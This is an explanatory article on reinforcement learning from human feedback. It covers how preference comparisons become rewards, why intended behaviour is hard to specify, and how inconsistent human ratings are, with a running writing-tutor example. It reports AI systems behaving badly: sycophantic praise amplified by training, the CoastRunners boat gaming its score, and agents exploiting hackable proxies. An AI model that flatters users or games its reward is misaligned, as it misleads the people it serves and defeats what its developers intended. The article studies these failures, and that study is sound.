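# Why AI is hard to steer with human feedback, and how to teach it

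## How human feedback trains a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its output. People compare answers from the model, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and training then pushes the first model towards answers that the second predicts people will like. Developers use RLHF mostly on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model first learns to continue text from the internet, which is a different task from answering a question well. RLHF is part of post-training, the later stage in which developers turn the text predictor into an assistant.

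Human feedback lets people train a system without writing its goal as a formula. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a rule that scores what the system does, and for many tasks no one knows how to write one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of training a robot to scramble an egg, where a simple rule based on the robot's sensor readings will often reward behaviour nobody wanted. People could demonstrate the task instead, but they can recognise many behaviours they cannot perform, and comparing two attempts is much easier for them.

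Suppose a language model works as a writing tutor, commenting on student essays. Given an essay that opens well but loses its argument halfway, it can praise the essay warmly, point out both the strength and the flaw, or criticize the essay bluntly. Its teacher, the person or company whose wishes the training should convey, wants comments that help students improve.

### From comparisons to a score

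Training usually starts from a model that developers have already tuned on good example answers. Such a model is a policy, which means it assigns a probability to each possible answer to any prompt. The base policy is the model before training on the reward begins. Suppose the tutor's base policy responds to the uneven essay with praise 30% of the time, a balanced comment 50% of the time and blunt criticism 20% of the time.

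Developers sample several answers to the same prompt and show them to raters, the people who compare or score answers to produce training data. A rater marks the better of two answers. The developers use many thousands of these choices to train a reward model, which is often a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. That number, called the reward, predicts how much raters would like the answer.

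To get from choices to numbers, most developers rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

With no gap, the chance that a rater prefers the first answer is 50%. With a gap of 0.5 it is 62%, and with a gap of 2 it is 88%. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work the same way. The difference between two players' Elo points gives the odds of the game.

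If 62% of the tutor's raters prefer praise to the balanced comment, and 88% prefer the balanced comment to the blunt one, then rewards of 0.5 for praise, 0 for balance and −2 for bluntness fit both facts. These rewards also imply that 92% would choose praise over bluntness, even if no rater saw that pair. The zero point is arbitrary. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the policy that training should produce. A reward therefore measures how an answer compares with other answers to the same prompt, and three poor comments can have the same differences in reward as three good ones.

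Developers fit the reward model by making the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible under it. For each comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. If the model scored the chosen answer 2 points above the other, the loss is 0.13; if it scored that answer 2 points below, the loss is 2.13. The loss is therefore large when the model confidently disagrees with the rater, and some of these disagreements are the rater's mistakes. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%, however large the difference in scores.

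### From a score to a trained policy

Now the raters can go home, at least for a while. The policy produces answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of answers that score well. There is a catch: the reward model has learned from answers much like those of the base policy, and its scores become unreliable for text that looks very different. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for distance from the base policy, and training maximises

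average reward − (1/β) × KL(policy ‖ base policy)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is the average, over the answers the policy now gives, of the logarithm of the ratio of new probability to old. At β = 1, an answer whose probability has doubled loses 0.69 points of reward. At β = 4, it loses only 0.17. A larger β thus means more optimisation pressure, a stronger push towards high reward. Many papers, including those by Rafailov and colleagues, multiply the penalty by β instead, as does Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In their notation, a larger β keeps the model closer to its start.

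This trade-off has an exact solution. For a prompt x and an answer y, with π₀ as the base policy, the ideal trained policy is

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × e^(β × r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Under π*, each answer's probability is its base probability multiplied by the exponential of β times its reward, then divided by the total Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. For any policy π, the average reward minus the penalty equals (1/β) × (log Z(x) − KL(π ‖ π*)). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only between identical distributions, so the best policy is π*.

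For the tutor the formula gives these probabilities:

| Comment | Reward | Base policy | β = 1 | β = 4 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm praise | 0.5 | 30% | 48% | 82% | 99% |
| Balanced | 0 | 50% | 49% | 18% | 1% |
| Blunt | −2 | 20% | 3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Only 62% of raters shared this preference, but at β = 10 the tutor follows it 99 times in 100. Real training only approximates this result, because the algorithm takes a finite number of steps and Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which would take far too much computation. Still, the formula is right about the main point, that training reweights what the base policy could already produce, so an answer with a base probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward.

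Developers can also skip the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to express an answer's reward as (1/β) times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. That term cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one answer's reward from another's, so developers can fit the policy directly to the raters' choices. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), this did as well as the full procedure or better. The policy serves as its own reward model, and the method still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption.

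### From backflips to chatbots

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the method to two groups who independently proposed learning from preferences in 2011. The name RLHF came a decade later. Christiano and colleagues scaled up the approach in 2017. Their contractors read a task description of a sentence or two, watched pairs of video clips lasting one or two seconds, and typically took three to five seconds to choose between them. The system needed feedback on less than 1% of its interactions with its environment. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a task with no obvious reward function.

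*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used the same procedure to turn GPT-3, a general-purpose language model, into InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers. The training set for this step had about 13,000 prompts. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairwise comparisons. The last step used 31,000 prompts and no human labels, only the reward model's scores.

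Despite its problems, RLHF made models much more useful. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. When the two models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT invented facts 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

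### What human ratings do in 2026

Human comparisons are now one source of reward among several. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two others: verifiable rewards, where a program checks an answer against a known solution, mostly in mathematics and coding, and rubric rewards, where an AI judge marks an answer against a list of criteria. According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), reward models built on preferences apply almost anywhere but are opaque, while automatic checks are reliable but need something to check. No program can check from the text of a comment whether it will make a student a better writer. For such work, rubrics and preferences are the two dominant forms of supervision, according to *JudgmentBench* (2026).

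The published recipes that Lambert collects show a shift from preference data towards rewards for answers that can be checked. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million preference pairs, followed by a small final stage of training with verifiable rewards on about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, relied mainly on large-scale training on checkable problems and used preference reward models at the end to improve its general answers. In 2026, some developers train separate specialist models and merge their skills into one model.

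The leading companies disclose less, but people are still involved. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 describes post-training that aims at the values in the company's constitution, a written specification of how the model should behave. It also says that crowd workers help with "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among its post-training data. Neither document gives amounts, and Lambert writes that the exact mix of human and AI preference data behind the latest models is unknown.

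Cost is one reason to use less human feedback. Lambert puts a smaller contract for preference data at around $500,000, and reports that much of the remaining human work is now in writing prompts and in tasks at the edge of what models can do. AI judges are cheaper, but *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that their preferences differed substantially from people's when both compared long answers. Human choices can also influence training indirectly. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) uses existing preference pairs to train both the model that writes the rubric and the model that applies it, aiming to recover the order in which people ranked the answers. So human approval probably still shapes open-ended answers more than the declining share of direct human ratings suggests.

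### What the teacher wants, what raters approve, what the score predicts

Three quantities are easy to confuse here. The intended behaviour is what a fully informed teacher would want the model to do. For the tutor, that means giving comments that help students write better. Rater approval is what raters pick when they see two comments side by side, and it serves as a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for the intended behaviour. Predicted approval is the reward model's estimate of that pick. This estimate is the reward, a proxy for rater approval, and it is the only one of the three quantities that the training algorithm receives.

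Developers can measure how well a reward model predicts human approval. In the InstructGPT project, reward models predicted the choices of raters whose data they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and the choices of raters whose data had been left out 69.6% of the time. Two raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so by this measure a reward model predicted a rater's choice nearly as well as another rater would.

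There is no such figure for the gap between approval and the intended behaviour, because the data doesn't record the intended behaviour. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged where this gap could arise. Their raters hadn't written the users' prompts, so they had to guess what the users meant. The raters put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, because those were what the researchers really cared about. The researchers described the resulting model as aligned to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the raters and themselves.

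The tutor's raters lean slightly towards praise, perhaps because praise is pleasant to read and they never see the student's next essay. The reward model correctly predicts that lean, and strong training turns even this slight lean into near-constant praise. The comparisons don't show whether the balanced comment would have helped the student more. This is one route to sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with or flattering users when good judgment calls for something else.

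*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) sorts the method's problems by the step where they arise: collecting the feedback, fitting the reward model, or training the policy. In the first step, teachers may be unclear about what they want and raters may be inconsistent. The second step reduces many people's judgments to one score, and the third amplifies that score's errors.

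## Why the intended behaviour is hard to put into words

Ratings would be unnecessary if the teacher could write down what good behaviour is and reward the model for matching it. This works for a sum with a known answer. To train the writing tutor this way, someone would have to say what makes a comment on an essay good. An experienced teacher can often tell at a glance whether a comment will help a student, but still struggle to explain how they can tell.

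### Knowing more than one can tell

The best-known account of this gap comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who called such knowledge tacit. His *Tacit Knowing* (1962) begins with skills. A cyclist stays upright without knowing how, and may even believe a wrong explanation of it. People also recognise a friend's face at once, though any description they gave would fit millions of strangers. British police tried to get round this with 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features, from which a witness put together a likeness, but the likeness was still only one clue among others.

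Polanyi's explanation is that people rely on the details while attending to the whole, and can't rely on a detail and attend to it at the same time. For example, a batsman who looks at the bat misses the ball. Careful study can recover some of the details, but a learner who has the full list must still find the knack of combining them. Teaching by example also leaves a gap, because the pupil has to work out what the examples share, which the teacher could not say.

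Some philosophers think Polanyi took this too far. Preston (2022) argues that the theory suits some of Polanyi's cases better than others. Thornton (2020), in *Tacit knowledge second stab*, denies that recognition always depends on details the person is unaware of. Someone may see exactly which features of the sleeve and shoulder mark a raincoat as theirs, and lack words for them only when the coat isn't there. On this view, people can convey tacit knowledge, but only by pointing things out in context to someone able to see what they mean. This seems closer to the tutor's case. A teacher can point to the sentence where an essay goes wrong, but a reward function has to score comments on essays that no teacher has looked at.

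Examples also leave open how to continue in new cases. Thornton recounts Ludwig Wittgenstein's story of a pupil who learns to continue a series by adding 2, does so correctly up to 1000, and then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. The pupil believes this is the same rule. Every number up to 1000 fits both "add 2" and "add 2 up to 1000, then add 4", and any further explanation can also be misread. People rarely misunderstand one another this badly, because they share a great deal of training and habit.

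### Mistaken reasons

Suppose the teacher tries anyway, choosing between pairs of comments and explaining each choice so that a developer can turn the explanations into a rule. The teacher might make excellent choices but give the wrong reasons for them.

In one of several small experiments described in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), 52 passers-by looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when the interviewer asked for their reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when asked about it directly.

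In another experiment, closer to the tutor's work, 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib, which made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the passage (less than 0.1 on a 7-point scale). Yet 86% of those who had read the description said it made the passage more moving. Students who hadn't read it predicted much the same influence, which suggests that both groups shared a theory of what moves readers. A rule based on their reports would reward a detail that had no detectable effect.

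Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged weaknesses in their evidence. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The researchers had also looked for situations in which people would be wrong, though their own guesses about what would matter were no better than the participants'. And they accepted that people are sometimes right about their reasons. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) goes further and argues that the stocking experiment doesn't discredit introspection, because introspection concerns the process of deciding and not the causes behind it. That may be a fair defence of introspection, but it is little help to a developer, who needs to know which features of a comment caused the teacher to prefer it.

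### What optimisation does to an incomplete description

Any description the teacher writes will leave things out. This is often harmless between people, but it matters more when a powerful process searches for whatever scores best under the description.

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) makes the argument with a story. Someone in a wheelchair has a mother inside a burning building and owns an Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. The device can't take instructions in English, so the owner makes a reset less likely the further the mother gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. The owner would have ruled this out but didn't think of it, because people don't consider plans they find abhorrent. This is why "get my mother out" feels like a complete instruction. If the owner forbids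 explosions, the mother falls from a window and breaks her neck.

Each such patch records one judgment about one course of events, and there are far too many of these to list. The owner also can't tell beforehand which values will matter. The mother's life matters, but so do her health, her state of mind and perhaps the family dog. Yudkowsky concludes that no safe wish is "smaller than an entire human morality".

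This is too strong for weaker devices. The pump multiplies the ordinary probability of each outcome by the chance that the outcome escapes a reset, then rescales. The formula for the ideal trained policy has the same form. Suppose a rescue has a probability of 1 in 100 and an explosion 1 in a million. If the explosion is ten times as likely as the rescue to escape a reset, the rescue is still a thousand times as likely to happen. If the explosion is a million times as likely to escape, it becomes 100 times as likely to happen as the rescue. So the danger of an incomplete wish depends on the optimisation pressure behind it and on how likely the bad outcomes were to begin with. A policy that training keeps close to a sensible base policy may need a much shorter description than a genie would.

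Real training can still go wrong in the same way. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players score by hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race quickly. Instead, the agent circled in a lagoon, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but it scored on average 20% more than human players. DeepMind (2020) calls this specification gaming and points out that the learning algorithm is not at fault, since it was designed to find a high score and did so.

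*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) suggests that even a careful designer may not find a simplified reward, or proxy, that is safe to maximise. A proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. If the policy may be any assignment of probabilities to actions, then every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards is constant. The theorem doesn't establish how large the loss will be, or whether training will find such a change of policy.

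### A rule for the tutor

Here is an attempt to describe a good comment on the essay that loses its argument halfway. Each row adds a requirement and gives a bad comment that meets it and all the requirements above it.

| Requirement | A comment that passes | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Name a strength and a weakness, and suggest a change | "Vivid opening. You misspelled 'definitely'. Correct it." | It ignores the lost argument |
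| The weakness must be the most serious one | "Vivid opening, but the argument drifts. Use this instead", followed by a new second half | The student has nothing left to do |
| Don't write the student's text | "Vivid opening, but the argument drifts. Make it stronger." | The student doesn't know how |
| Suggestions must be specific | Praise for the opening, then thirty precise instructions for repairing the argument | A fourteen-year-old gives up |
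| Make at most two suggestions | Praise for the opening and two sound suggestions about structure, on an essay that describes violence at home | Someone should have asked whether the student is safe |

The second requirement also assumes the skill that the teacher was trying to spell out. A program can check whether a comment contains a suggestion, but checking whether it names the most serious weakness requires someone who knows which weakness that is. Rule writers have to choose between checkable terms, which leave gaps, and words like "serious", which rely on the judgment of whoever applies the rule.

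The harm from these gaps depends on how the developer turns the rule into a reward. If the reward is pass or fail, every passing comment gets the same reward, so under the ideal formula training doesn't change their relative proportions. If nine in ten of the base policy's passing comments were good, nine in ten will still be good after training. A points system is riskier because, with one point per specific suggestion and β = 1, training multiplies the odds of a twelve-suggestion comment relative to a two-suggestion one by e^10, or about 22,000.

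### When specialists write the reward

People with the right training might write better rewards. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people write rewards. All had used reinforcement learning in research, studied its methods or passed a class that covered it in depth. Most were PhD students, and seven were advanced undergraduates. Each had an hour and received $40, plus a $10 bonus for anyone who finished in the top ten.

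The task was a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent had 200 steps and was supposed to spend as many of them as possible not hungry. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and at each step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The participants had to choose four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Giving one point for every step without hunger and zero otherwise matches the goal exactly, and every algorithm on offer could learn from it, but 97% of participants wrote something more complicated.

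When food and water were in adjacent corners, the best policy under 83% of the reward functions achieved the goal. When they were in opposite corners, this fell to 47%. More than half of the participants had therefore written a reward function that favoured the wrong behaviour in at least some layouts.

The main cause was that most participants (83%) took the natural approach of ranking the four states by how good each seemed and assigning numbers to match. One gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. Reinforcement learning adds rewards up over time, so a sensible-looking ranking can favour the wrong behaviour. When the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance in the smaller of the researchers' two grids, the agent eats for about ten steps before thirst returns and earns 10 points. It then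 loses 9 points walking back to the water and gains 2.7 on the next walk to the food. That makes 3.7 points in 28 steps, even if it doesn't get thirsty on the way to the food. An agent that just stands at the water and drinks earns 8.4 in the same time, so the best policy under this reward is to drink forever. Only 30% of the participants remarked on how rewards accumulate.

Trial and error did not reliably help. Participants tried about four reward functions each. Of the 22 who tried several and ended with one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had passed over another that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This was one toy task with a short time limit, so the figures may not apply to professional work. In a separate survey of 24 practitioners, though, 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. The result is striking because tacit knowledge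 played no part in it, since the participants knew exactly what they wanted and it can be stated in one line.

### What fills the gaps between people

People often give one another incomplete instructions and usually get what they wanted. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain this in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) by comparing reward functions with contracts. A complete contract would fix the payment for every action in every circumstance. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee every circumstance, drafting takes effort, and courts can't verify some facts. Even a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

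Reward designers face the same limits. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) describes a hypothetical robot whose designer never thought of lava. When the robot encounters lava, its terrain detector produces a meaningless reading. The reward depends on that reading, so it is arbitrary, and the robot may drive straight into the lava.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider a worker who earns a fixed sum for each box carried across a room. If a vase is in the way one day, the worker walks round it, even though the contract doesn't mention vases, because everyone involved understands the contract to include an unwritten term against breaking things. Courts enforce such terms, employers and neighbours punish people who ignore them, and most workers would be ashamed to break the vase anyway. By contrast, a robot with the same written contract as its reward function loses no reward by knocking the vase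 over.

A general instruction to disturb as little as possible wouldn't fix this. If the boxes hold medical equipment for trauma patients, nobody cares about the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will need to predict what a community would condemn in any situation they encounter. They also cite a more modest lesson from economics. Paying teachers by test scores leads them to teach to the test, so when only part of a job is measurable, it can be better to reward that part weakly.

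Today's language models meet much of the first demand. They have learned from vast amounts of text in which people state norms, break them and argue about them. A current chatbot won't suggest blowing up the building to get someone's mother out, and if the teacher asked only for helpful feedback, it would avoid most of the bad comments in the table. This is a change since 2018, and one reason developers can now write specifications in ordinary language.

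A model's understanding of what the teacher wants does not determine what training will reward. In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky says the wishes argument was always about the complexity of what developers must get an AI to value, not about what it could understand. The training formula includes the reward but not what the policy knows about the teacher's wishes. If raters lean towards praise, training makes praise more likely, even in a model that could explain why the balanced comment is better. General knowledge of norms also leaves out much about this teacher's situation, such as how much the school cares about spelling, or that the student nearly gave up after the last harsh comment.

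### Choosing instead of describing

All this makes a strong case for human feedback, because a rater who compares two answers never has to state a rule. Christiano and colleagues used 900 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, land upright and flip again. If each comparison is a choice between two clips, 900 of them carry at most 900 bits, about as much as 110 characters of text. That is too few characters to specify how a robot's motors should move to produce a backflip. Comparisons can teach a complex behaviour with so little information because they concern what the robot is doing at that stage of its training.

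Giving feedback also takes less foresight. The owner of the Outcome Pump has to imagine the explosion in advance, while a rater only has to dislike it when they see it. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human evaluation might have stopped the boat from going in circles. But the feedback has to continue as the behaviour changes. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies.

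Human choices can even work better than a formula written for the same purpose. In one walking task, a robot learned better from people's comparisons than from automatic comparisons based on the task's official reward function. The raters were told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The official function also had a bonus for standing upright, but it was less useful. This was a single run, so it shows only that such a result is possible.

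The backflip was also an easy case for feedback. The researchers judged it themselves, knew what they wanted, and could see nearly everything that mattered in a brief clip. In the video game Q*bert, where short clips can be confusing, an agent trained on real human comparisons never got past the first level. A reward model must also extend the raters' choices to answers they never saw, much as Wittgenstein's pupil had to continue the series past 1000. For the tutor, comparisons can replace a description only if a rater who saw the same two comments next week would make the same choice, and if the chosen comment helps the student more.

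## When one person's judgments are inconsistent

Training data rarely show whether a rater would make the same choice twice, because each rater normally sees a pair of answers only once. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest. People compared answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT themselves, so nobody had to guess what the user meant. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

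Two coin flips match half the time, so these choices carry some information. How much depends on why the choices match 68% of the time. The rater may lean one way on every pair and follow that lean 80% of the time, in which case two choices match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 and every comparison is somewhat informative. Or the rater may have a firm preference on 36% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest, which also gives 0.36 + 0.64/2 = 0.68, but then almost two-thirds of the comparisons carry no information. (Raters could also call a tie the second time, which this arithmetic ignores.) A single retest can't distinguish between the two cases.

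Some judgments are more consistent than this. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two AI answers were, then scored some of the pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order. Their scores were highly stable. When the two answers were identical, they gave the top score in 46 of 48 cases. But which answer someone prefers depends much more on the person than similarity does, since similarity is close to a question of fact.

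### Answers without opinions

Political scientists noticed inconsistent answers long before AI developers did. In 1964 Philip Converse published an analysis of interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. By the arithmetic above, the result would be the same if 30% of people had firm opinions and 70% answered at random.

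Three rounds of interviews allowed a sharper test. If people's opinions had been drifting, their 1960 answers should have been closer to their 1958 answers than to their 1956 ones. If some people never changed and the rest answered at random, the 1956 answers should have predicted the 1960 ones just as well as the 1958 answers did. Converse found roughly this second pattern, and answers to one question, about the roles of government and private business in housing and electricity, fit it almost perfectly. Researchers now call an answer with no real opinion behind it a non-attitude.

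*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers should take this research seriously. It cites evidence that people without an opinion answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that offering "I don't know" as an option can dramatically change a survey's results. Raters have the further incentive of being paid to answer.

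*Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* examines the same series of interviews as Converse and rejects his conclusion that only 20 to 30% of Americans had true attitudes, partly because a real attitude can produce different responses at different times. Answers that look random may reflect a weak preference. Comparing two answers on a screen is also more concrete than judging housing policy, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They are more worried about questions of value, such as whether an answer is politically neutral or whether a request is harmful.

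### Preferences made on the spot

*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews decades of evidence that people with no ready opinion often form one when asked, building it from whatever the question brings to mind. The paper opens with an old joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them". Slovic thinks the evidence favours the third umpire's view, because people often have no preference until someone asks for it.

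The argument rests on a principle called invariance. If people have settled preferences, their choices shouldn't depend on the description of the options or the method of asking. In experiments, both affect people's choices.

The best-studied failure concerns the method. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, asked 261 students to choose between pairs of bets and later to put a price on each bet separately. In each pair, one bet offered a better chance of winning and the other a bigger prize. The students often chose the safer bet and then put a higher price on the riskier one. The two researchers repeated the experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, with chips worth 25 cents. One pair was:

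- an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, and otherwise a loss of 24
- a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips, and otherwise a loss of 5

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, and gamblers chose them about equally often. But of those who chose the first, 87% asked a higher price for the second.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people setting a price for a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little. People choosing between bets have no such starting point, so they give the odds more weight.

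Such inconsistency isn't always carelessness. Lichtenstein and Slovic published part of an interview with a student who had chosen the safer of two bets all three times he was asked. He had also priced each bet three times, putting the safer one at 400 points every time and the riskier one at 500, 650 and 550. On average the two bets were worth almost the same, about 386 and 385 points. He consistently chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Someone who acted on both judgments could lose points indefinitely. Starting with the riskier bet, he would swap it for the safer one, sell that for 400, and buy the riskier one back for at least 500.

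The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to discredit the finding and listed thirteen possible flaws, but the reversals still appeared in their experiment. According to Slovic, economists eventually eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Raters seldom work under such conditions, since they don't find out later that they chose the wrong answer.

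The other part of the principle fails when a change of wording changes the choice, which psychologists call a framing effect. People respond differently to the same treatment when it is described as having a 90% survival rate than when it is described as having a 10% death rate. Some framing effects may be reasonable. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues point out that people facing an unfamiliar choice may look to the context for relevant information. A surgeon who mentions survival instead of death may be hinting that the odds are good. On this view, constructing a preference is not irrational as long as people do it sensibly. It is still a problem for developers, because the reward model will apply the resulting preference in contexts where the hint is missing.

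People can also be asked either to score answers one at a time or to compare them in pairs. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) was an early test of whether these two methods agree for language models. People scored individual answers from Alpaca-7B, a small model of the time, on a scale of 1 to 7. Separately, people compared the same answers in pairs. The two methods gave the same result for only 41% of 500 pairs.

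Most of these disagreements are mild. In 45% of the pairs, one method gave a tie and the other a winner, which can easily happen on a seven-point scale. The methods gave opposite winners in only 14% of the pairs, but that is about a third of the pairs in which both gave a winner. In one example, the people comparing two answers preferred the dense one and found the other dull, while the people scoring them marked the dense one down for being dense and for not following the instructions. The researchers collected the two kinds of feedback independently, so some of these conflicts may be between different people rather than within one person.

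The judging method also affected which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, both supplied by an AI judge, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. They then measured how often people preferred those picks to a reference model's answers. When people compared answers directly, the reward model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on scores raised it by 5.3. When people scored answers instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5 points respectively.

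### Choices that go in circles

A person can also contradict themselves without any change of method. Suppose one of the writing tutor's raters compares three comments on an essay, each a little longer and more detailed than the last. The rater barely notices the extra length when comparing the short comment with the medium one, or the medium with the long, and picks the more detailed comment. When the rater compares the short comment with the long one, the difference in length is obvious, so they pick the short one. The rater therefore prefers long to medium, medium to short, and short to long. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, because the long comment would have to score higher than itself.

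The psychologist Amos Tversky produced cycles like this in 1969, using bets in which the odds improved slightly as the prize shrank. But he had chosen participants who seemed prone to them, and later researchers, including Michel Regenwetter and colleagues in 2011, have disputed how common true cycles are.

One reason for doubt is that a rater who changes their mind can appear to have cyclical preferences. Suppose a rater is always consistent in the moment, but their ranking of three answers is A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A a third of the time, and C, A, B a third of the time. This rater prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A two-thirds of the time each, so the totals form a cycle even though the rater's preferences never did. But any single ranking can satisfy at most two of "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so if the three probabilities add up to more than 2, no mixture of rankings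 can account for them.

The betting research also suggests that cycles are a minor part of the problem. In a 1990 experiment that Slovic describes, only 10% of the preference reversals involved a cycle, and the other 90% came from the change of method.

Switching criteria is a likely cause of cycles in a rater's judgments. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) gives the example of someone who judges two pairs of sentences by their grammar and a third pair by how fluently they read. The paper proposes using cycles to measure a rater's consistency, so that the rater doesn't have to judge the same items again. This only works if the data can contain cycles. OpenAI's contractors ranked up to nine InstructGPT answers at once, and a ranking can't contain a cycle, so the data couldn't show any cycles that separate comparisons would have revealed. When the data does contain cycles,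 the Bradley–Terry model averages them out. For the rater with the three varying rankings, it would give all three answers the same score and predict a 50% chance for every choice.

### Inconsistency in real rating data

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two public datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' replies on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people scored the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Few datasets include two scores from one person for the same item, so Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of prompts with nearly the same meaning that the same person had scored. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

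Both figures include differences that may be reasonable. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had identical replies. In the others, the person asked the same thing but scored a different reply. The PRISM figure is also fragile, since a check in the paper's appendix, using about 44,000 pairs, gives 55%. The PluriHarms figure comes from just seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers themselves thought one prompt was more harmful than the other in four of those pairs.

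That leaves three pairs that they judged equivalent:

| What both prompts ask about | Average harm scores | People whose two scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

One person scored the first reactor prompt 100 and the second 0. One prompt mentions ignoring alarms, and the other mentions maximising power output and suppressing automatic shutdown. A single researcher decided they amount to the same request. That seems right, though a rater could have read the second as an engineering question.

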